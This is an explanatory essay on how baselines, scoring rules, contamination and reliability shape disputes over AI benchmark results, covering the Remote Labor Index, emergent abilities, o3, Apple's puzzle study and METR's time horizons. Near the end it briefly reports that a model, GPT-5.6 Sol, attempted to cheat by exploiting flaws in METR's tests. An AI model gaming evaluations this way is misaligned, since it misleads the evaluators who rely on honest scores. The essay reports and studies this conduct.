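Mazeika and colleagues built a human comparison into their test, whereas people in the bar exam dispute chose a comparison group after seeing the score. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the test, the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. It consists of 240 freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. Professionals had already completed every project, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9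 hours and $633.

An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects where a majority accepts the agent's work. The best agent in the first round, Manus, reached 2.5%. Common failures included corrupt files and incomplete work, such as missing parts or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

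Mazeika and colleagues concluded from these results that AI agents were "near the floor" compared with professionals, but were steadily improving. The second conclusion was based on Elo ratings, which were calculated from evaluators' comparisons of the agents' work. Human work had a fixed rating of 1,000, and the agents ranged from 411 to 509, with newer models generally above older ones. Readers could therefore draw either conclusion from the paper, depending on whether they compared the agents with professionals or with earlier agents.

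Commentators also used different baselines. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* stressed that agents had failed on 97% of projects. By July 2026 the highest success rate had risen to about 16%, and Clark stressed the rise. He asked what would happen to online employment when the rate reached 80%, and he bet that AI's economically useful abilities were growing faster than people could find new advantages over it. Some of the contrast arises because the two were reacting to results nine months apart, but even the best agent was failing on about 84% of projects when Clark wrote.

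The rise came partly from a better model and partly from giving agents more time, software and feedback. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that agents in the first round had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until it finds the work satisfactory or the budget runs out. The budget was $150 per project for the top model, Claude Fable 5, and $50 for the others.

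Still, the models clearly affect the scores. The best score was only about 4% even with longer time limits and more software already in place. Under the later conditions, two models with the same $50 budget scored 6.3% and 8.3%, and Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

The November 2026 result is much higher. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the model an automation rate of 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate grew more than sixteenfold in about a year. Over the same period, the failure rate fell by about two fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%, so agents still failed on most projects.

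An AI could be as good as a freelancer and still have an automation rate below 100%. If a second freelancer, exactly as skilled as the first, redid every project, each would produce the better version equally often. Since ties count as successes, the second would match or beat the first at least half the time, but might not do so every time. His automation rate would therefore be between 50% and 100%. Fable 5.2's rate of 41.3% is 8.7 points below the bottom of that range and 58.7 points below 100%. However, this imaginary freelancer would need every speciality in the index, and a real one would probably fail most projects outside his own field.

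Adding cost changes the comparison again. Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much less the whole set of projects would cost if AI did each project it can complete acceptably at a lower price. Their formula leaves out money spent on failed attempts. In a hypothetical set of ten projects, people charge $600 per project, while an AI system charges $150 per attempt and succeeds on two. The formula Mazeika and colleagues use would show the total falling from $6,000 to $5,100, a saving of 15%. But a client who can't tell in advance which two will succeed would pay for ten AI attempts and then hire people for the other eight projects, for a total of $6,300.

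For that client, trying AI first saves money only if it succeeds more than 25% of the time (150/600). She also has to check each result, which raises the threshold. So the same AI system could look cheap to a researcher tracking the price of work and expensive to a client buying it.

Baselines also help to explain two verdicts on Fable 5.2. Mollick (2026) called the model "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published the day it was released. He defined AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual work that people can do on a computer, a definition that he said excludes most actual jobs. The research group Epoch AI applied the standards it uses for its own staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the original test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's work, such as designing graphics and drafting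 short articles.

The leading models in that October round earned 65% of the available points on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November, and found that none met the employee standard. Mollick and Hong could both be right, because an AI system can do most isolated computer tasks as well as most experts and still not do a particular job well enough for the employer to accept its work.

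### Disagreements that remain after people name a baseline

Two tests can use the same baseline and still give opposite impressions. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, both ask experts to compare AI output with a professional's work, and both can count ties in AI's favour. Brand and Burnham report that the best score in February 2026 was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the index is weighted towards visual and audio work that takes people several times as long. A claim that AI matches professionals therefore needs to specify the tasks as well as the professionals.

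This view has more trouble explaining disagreement in forecasting surveys. LEAP's experts disagreed about future FrontierMath scores even though the benchmark's problems and scoring rule were fixed, so nobody had to decide whether to compare AI with a student or a professor. Although different baselines can lead people to describe the same score differently, they cannot explain this disagreement over what the scores will be.

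### Moving the goalposts

Baselines can also change over time, and someone who always raises theirs once AI meets it never has to change their mind. People who expect rapid progress often complain that sceptics do this by naming something AI can't do, then calling it unimportant once AI does it and naming something harder.

The history of OSWorld shows how easily experts can end up using different baselines. On the first version, whose median task takes a person two minutes, top scores rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026, according to Clark. Researchers then released OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes about 1.6 hours, and the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks. Someone who looked only at the newest test would have seen AI fail most tasks in both years. The researchers had good reason to make a harder test, since a test that nearly every system passes can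 no longer show which systems are better.

Sceptics reply that a pass can reveal a flaw in the test. An exam can be a good test for people because those who pass it usually have other skills that it doesn't measure. A person who passes the bar exam has usually spent years studying law and can read a client's letter and ask what is missing. An AI system may pass without those skills. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train AI systems for a particular benchmark, much as schools coach students for a college entrance exam. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio falls because people learn that a high score without the ability is more likely than they had thought.

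This reply is circular unless critics have evidence of the test's flaw other than AI's passing it. AI's failures at the work the test was supposed to predict are good evidence. Critics of legal exams can point to hallucinations in legal research tools, and critics of work benchmarks can point to Epoch's tests on its own tasks.

A fair critic may still give more weight to a failure than to a pass. As an invented example, suppose she thinks a system that can do a certain job would pass a test 95% of the time and one that can't would pass 50% of the time, because the test leaves out the hardest parts of the job. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and cuts the odds that the system can do the job to a tenth. A pass has a ratio of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and nearly doubles them. She can reasonably treat a pass as weak evidence, but not as no evidence if a failure would have lowered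 her estimate. Someone who used the 2.5% result to argue that AI could not do freelance work should therefore raise their estimate of its ability at least somewhat after the 41.3% result.

The same rule applies to enthusiasts. If someone predicted that a model would match professionals, and it fell short, but they then praise it for beating last year's model, they have also changed the baseline after seeing the result.

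The timing of an objection helps show whether it is fair or just an excuse. In February 2026, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%, Brand and Burnham wrote that even high scores on it would not show that AI could automate whole professions, because the projects were too self-contained. Anyone who makes that argument about a score of 41.3% is applying a standard that was public before the result. An objection first raised after AI does well on a test may still be correct, but the person raising it has more to prove. Brand and Burnham also wrote that tests of more complete tasks, in the messy conditions of real work, would provide stronger evidence.

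## The view that a benchmark score does not measure what it seems to

Brand and Burnham's warning about the Remote Labor Index concerned what a high score would mean, not what to compare it with. Two experts can agree on the score and the baseline but still disagree about the AI's ability because they differ on what the test measures.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. That ability, the construct, is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles on language model benchmarks, a model that does well on a test with high construct validity for intelligence is in some sense intelligent, but a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

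Low scores can also mislead. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, retrained many copies of a small language model and tested them on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Random guessing would earn 25%, but some copies scored close to 0% because they failed to answer in the required format. Their scores therefore showed very little about their knowledge of law or history.

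### Leaked questions and all-or-nothing scoring

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, and many test questions are on the web. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that when developers don't disclose their training data, outsiders can't tell whether a model has learned to solve a kind of problem or has memorized the answers.

Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions on a 100-question test without having seen them before, but 30 were in its training data and it has memorized the answers. It will score about 30 + 0.4 × 70 = 58, compared with about 40 on new questions of the same difficulty. Test designers can detect this gap with a holdout set, which is a set of questions they keep from developers. They can also keep most of the test private. Only 12 FrontierMath problems are public, according to Our World in Data.

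Unsolved research problems offer stronger protection because they have no known answer to leak. Someone still has to check that the problem is unsolved, because earlier solutions can be forgotten, as happened with a 1977 solution to an Erdős problem.

The scoring rule can also distort results. Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose an answer consists of ten tokens and the model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer then multiplies that chance by itself ten times:

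| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 65% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

Per-token accuracy rises by 15 percentage points from each row to the next, which removes 1.5 errors from the average answer. The model would seem to improve steadily with partial credit, but with all-or-nothing scoring it barely seems to improve until per-token accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, when its score jumps from 11% to 60%. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that gets half of its tokens right has a 91% chance of scoring zero on 100 such questions and appearing to have no ability at all.

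### Emergent abilities

That arithmetic is at the centre of a dispute that began in 2022, when Wei, Tay and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models, and they collected dozens of examples. On a set of arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

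One of their examples shows how a flat curve can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps in ability came from the scoring. They collected GPT-3 models' answers to two kinds of arithmetic problem and scored the same answers in two ways. As the models grew, accuracy jumped, but the number of wrong tokens fell steadily. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

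Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under only two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Finally, they produced jumps in image models, which had not shown any before, by changing the scoring. For example, they gave a model credit only if it classified every image in a group correctly.

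The two sides agreed on several points. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual improvement, and they had found a smoother measure that improved while accuracy stayed flat. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and claimed only that some reported ones appeared to be mirages. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, no one disputed that large models can complete tasks that small ones can't. The two sides disagreed about whether a jump in the score showed a sudden change in the model, and whether anyone could have predicted it.

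One reply was that the jump matters even if its cause is gradual. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of a user who asks for 15 + 23 and wants 38. Giving partial credit for 37 does little to show whether the model can add. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the model to an athlete in training. The height she can jump grows steadily, but her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks, especially those that need long reasoning, are like the hurdle because every step has to succeed. People often can't list the steps until they have solved the task, so they can't use progress on each step to predict when a model will complete the whole task.

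Other researchers tested whether the jumps disappear under smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU and three other benchmarks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. On the two exam benchmarks where they tried smoother measures, they still found a threshold. One of those measures also improved somewhat before the threshold, which makes the evidence less clear, but Du and colleagues reply that such a change does not always mean better performance.

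Schaeffer found a limit to his own remedy in later work with a larger team. On a multiple-choice test, a model's answer depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If the probability of the right option rises from 30% to 40% but that of one wrong option rises from 20% to 45%, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured the effect on a science benchmark. For about 90% of the questions, the raw probability of the right answer rose closely in line with the computing power used in training. Once they rescaled that probability against the other options, the same was true of only about 40%, and smoother scoring did not restore the lost predictability.

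Zhao and colleagues suggest that each side was partly right. They trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned the skill and a group that had not, with few in between. The split remained under smoother scoring, so the metric did not cause it. But the share of models that learned the skill grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model of each size, as researchers usually do, could see a sudden jump at a size determined by chance.

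The dispute is now partly settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp changes under smooth metrics and inside models during training. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024 OpenAI announced results for o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. They included scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5%.

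The higher score was expensive. To get it, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, compared with six attempts and an estimated $26 in the cheaper setting. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. The o3 figures depend on an assumed price, because OpenAI had not set one. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original estimate for running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles as $6,677. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run.

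OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training and tested o3 on different ones, so this was not a leak. But the training made it harder to judge how well o3 handles new kinds of problem, because the model had already been trained on this kind. ARC Prize said it had not tested a version without that training and could not tell how much the training had helped.

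o3's cheaper setting scored 82.8% on the public puzzles, seven points above its score on the private ones. This is only weak evidence that o3 was overfitted to the public puzzles. With only 100 private puzzles, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, by a rough calculation.

ARC Prize nevertheless called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and argued that computing power alone could not have produced it from an earlier model such as GPT-4. In the same article, it said that o3 was not artificial general intelligence because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Someone who gives more weight to the practice and the cost could accept every number in the article and conclude only that o3 was very good at ARC puzzles, not that it could adapt to unfamiliar problems in general.

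The second set of results came from FrontierMath. OpenAI's Mark Chen said that o3 could score over 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which use a great deal of computing power for each answer. The next-best model had solved 2% of the problems, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing, for which OpenAI would get the problems but not the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more.

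The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on FrontierMath's problems. In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one person urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse. Others worried about uses that the agreement might not cover. A company could keep the problems out of its training data but still use them to choose between versions of a model, and the chosen version's score would then overstate its general ability. Someone replying from OpenAI's side denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

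Nobody in this dispute produced evidence that OpenAI had broken the agreement. Both sides accepted that OpenAI had access to most of the solutions. They disagreed about how much weight to give a score when outsiders had to trust the company that reported it.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the independent scores were much lower. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its results on 18 April and put the model at about 10%. According to The Decoder, the released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI with low computing power and 53% with medium. It scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test.

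These scores don't show that the December results were false. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model was not the one it had tested in December. Epoch AI also used a different version of FrontierMath, with 290 problems instead of 180, and suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. The drop isn't good evidence of a leak either, because OpenAI had already seen most of the problems in Epoch AI's test. If o3 had memorised their solutions, the released model should have done well on them too. A comparison with the holdout set would have been a better test for a leak. The lower scores do show that many people who heard "o3 scored 25%" in December would have been wrong to expect that score from the model they could use in April.

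Later models have far surpassed o3's ARC-AGI scores. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a near-perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark, which has a completely different format. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), ARC Prize itself measured 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful set-up. OpenAI's figure was 98.6% in the draft it sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published version. The company said that such adjustments were normal. AI systems can now do very well on this family of tests, but the conditions behind a score still matter. We also can't tell from GPT-6 Astra's success how much of o3's 2024 score came from practice.

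### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 the roles reversed. Sceptics drew a strong conclusion from low scores, and their critics said the test did not measure what it seemed to.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple compared reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with similar standard models. One pair was DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The test was four puzzles that the researchers could make harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river.

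On easy puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models delay the collapse but "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations" as standard ones. They also gave the models the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and it made little difference. This is perhaps their best evidence, since a model that can reason should be able to follow instructions.

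*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that appeared the same month, argued that the test's scoring rule counted other things as failures of reasoning. It did not dispute that the models had failed under that rule. Its human author credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One problem was the length of the answer. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. At ten tokens per move, the 15-disk answer takes about 330,000 tokens, more than the models could write in one reply. The comment adds that the models showed some awareness of their limits. A model that stops because the list is too long gets the same zero as one that cannot solve the puzzle.

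Long answers also raise the scoring problem from the emergence dispute. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, its chance of a perfect solution is 77% with 8 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. A score can therefore fall sharply even though the model is equally good at every move.

The other objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. In all the river puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, but the researchers included puzzles of that size and marked the models wrong for not solving them. A model that correctly answered "impossible" would also have scored zero.

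The comment framed the question as "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". It also reported a follow-up test in which several models had to write a short program that would print the moves for the 15-disk puzzle, instead of listing every move themselves. They did very well, which suggests that they knew the procedure. The result is weaker evidence that they could reason their way to it, because programming textbooks often use the Tower of Hanoi as an exercise and the models had probably seen the program many times.

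The two sides partly meant different things by "reasoning". The Apple researchers had found a real weakness if reasoning includes carrying out a long procedure without a slip, but a list of thousands of moves is a poor test if reasoning means working out what the procedure should be. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that thought is often treated as something a system either has at a human level or lacks entirely, and cites the Apple paper's conclusion as an example. People also differ in how well they handle long or complex problems, but no one infers that those who do worse cannot think.

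The objection about the river puzzles is settled, because anyone can check that the large ones are impossible. The program test makes it hard to argue that the models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they did not know how to solve it, but it does not refute the narrower finding that they could not reliably write out a long solution.

Results from later models have weakened the broader claim of a fundamental limit. The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 completed a long, original argument. But it was a newer model doing a different task, so its success doesn't explain why R1 failed at the disk puzzle a year earlier.

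## The view that one success and a success rate answer different questions

OpenAI's model finds the disproof of the unit distance conjecture only about half the time. That hardly matters to mathematicians, because one correct argument settles the question. A company using the same model to check invoices would care a great deal if the model got half of them wrong. When experts argue about whether AI "can" do something, some are thinking of cases like the proof and others of cases like the invoices.

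### The case for each side

People who stress single successes treat them as existence proofs. In mathematics, one example proves that a thing exists, however many earlier searches failed. Similarly, anyone who believed that no language model could do original mathematics had to give up that belief after one valid example.

They add that reliability usually follows. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests AI systems, found some evidence for this when it compared two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on six public tasks that the older model did not always solve. On three of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 25% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Opus 4.6 also reached 83% and 100% on two tasks that Opus 4.5 had never solved, but it failed the sixth every time. It was released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Six tasks are very few, though, and four came from a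 set of optimisation problems, a type of work that Opus 4.6 does particularly well.

People who stress success rates reply that nobody can plan around an unreliable ability. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives figures that support both sides. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that would probably take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that her forecasts had been too low. She also pointed to projects that would take people weeks or months, such as a C compiler and a port of a large game. A manager choosing day-long tasks to hand over without supervision would start with the four that Opus 4.6 solved reliably. The compiler would help her less, because a single project doesn't give a success rate and companies seldom publicise their failures.

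Rates matter for harm as well. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 100 conversations has a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong, but a million conversations a day would produce about 100 dangerous answers.

### Two calculations

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so the chance of at least one success is 87%.

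Suppose a task has 100 steps, an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing the task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Number of tries or steps | At least one success, at 2% per try | Every step right, at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 99% |
| 10 | 18% | 90% |
| 50 | 64% | 61% |
| 100 | 87% | 37% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 5% |

A system can produce an impressive demonstration even if it nearly always fails. Long tasks require many correct steps in a row, so a system can fail most of them despite nearly always getting the next step right.

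The value of the 87% depends on how much it costs to recognise a success. At 2% per try, a success takes 50 tries on average. If each try costs $5 and a computer can check the answers for free, a success costs an average of $250. If an expert has to check every answer at $200 each, the average rises to $10,250. Repeated tries therefore pay off more easily for formal proofs, which software can check, than for legal memos.

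The calculation also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. A system could also average 2% by always solving two problems in every hundred and never solving the rest, and then trying again would not help. Real systems seem to fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would have solved 99.9% of the tasks. Because a third of them were apparently out of reach, extra attempts could not have raised the share much above two thirds.

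The 37% is too low for a system that can repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes half of them, its chance of finishing rises to 61%, and if it fixes nine in ten, the chance rises to 90%. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which early errors raised the later error rate of models that did not reason before answering. The model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned first. Prompting a model to reconsider can also make it change correct answers to wrong ones.

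### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how reliability falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person with relevant expertise, so an AI system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

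The suite that METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they ranged from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no successful human attempt, it estimates the time. Each AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

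chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/2. For the chance to be 80%, (*t*/*h*)^β has to equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). It is half the 50% horizon if β is 2, a quarter if β is 1, and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

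*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. The ratio between the two, about 5.5, corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8, and the 99% horizon on the same curve would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it has too few tasks to measure them. It would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

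Accumulating mistakes explain part of the gap. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores the idea that success decays with task length much as a radioactive substance decays over time. The system with 99% accuracy per step follows this pattern, with a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps and an 80% chance of finishing 22, so its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, the ratio was less than a fifth. Tasks of the same length also differ in how hard they are for AI. Models therefore fail some short tasks and complete some long ones, so their success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer.

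The curve can also make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. METR changed Opus 4.6's results to count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately, and a few surprising failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve.

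The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025. In March 2026, after correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter, it estimated Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours. By May it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

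These trends partly support the claim that reliability follows success. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. GPT-5's two horizons were about two and a half doublings apart, so the 80% horizon would take about 17 months to reach GPT-5's 50% horizon at the original pace, or about nine months at the latest pace. METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same trend but has not measured them.

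### Criticisms of the time horizon, and METR's replies

Many critics object that people read the numbers too precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR largely agrees. In its note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), one of the original authors admitted that he did not know whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He stands by the long-run rate of growth, which depends less on any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026), working outside METR, supports him in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finding that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

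The 80% horizon is less well supported. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates it roughly tenfold by ignoring how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. METR's own checks suggest it could instead be too low, since some reasonable alternative curves double it. METR has called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought", so it is a poor basis for a precise claim about reliability.

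Other critics doubt that equal multiples of task length mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so improvement can speed up or slow down even while the doubling time stays steady.

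A few tasks can also have a large effect on the result. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and that AI companies train their models on similar work. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 and keeps most tasks private, but leaving out the public ones still cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can matter. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting flaws in the tests.

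The most important objection is that METR's tasks differ from real work because they are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can score. METR agrees and warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. It compares the human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project. Horizons are also 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. In the November update, METR added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

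In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. His figures, as Faisal reports them, put the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Naam estimated that METR's chart would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. He rested this estimate on the models' scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not on METR's measurements of them, and converting those scores into time horizons adds error.

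Impossible tasks could also distort the company figures, an objection that Naam discusses. If a fifth of employees' requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no AI system can score above 80% overall. These problems make "33 times" and "41 times" rough estimates. But OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do worse on tasks from its own staff than on METR's original tests, which is good reason to think the gap is real.

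### Trials with software developers

A trial can measure the average effect of AI on real work, including the attempts that waste time. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) notes that the developers believed AI had sped them up.

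Vivid successes could produce that kind of mistake. If AI saves an hour on one task but adds ten minutes to each of nine others, the developer ends up 30 minutes behind but may remember the hour saved. The trial's headline result shows that skilled users who report sincerely can get even the direction of an effect wrong, but it does not show whether vivid successes were the cause.

The result describes early 2025 tools, and METR had trouble updating it. The new trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

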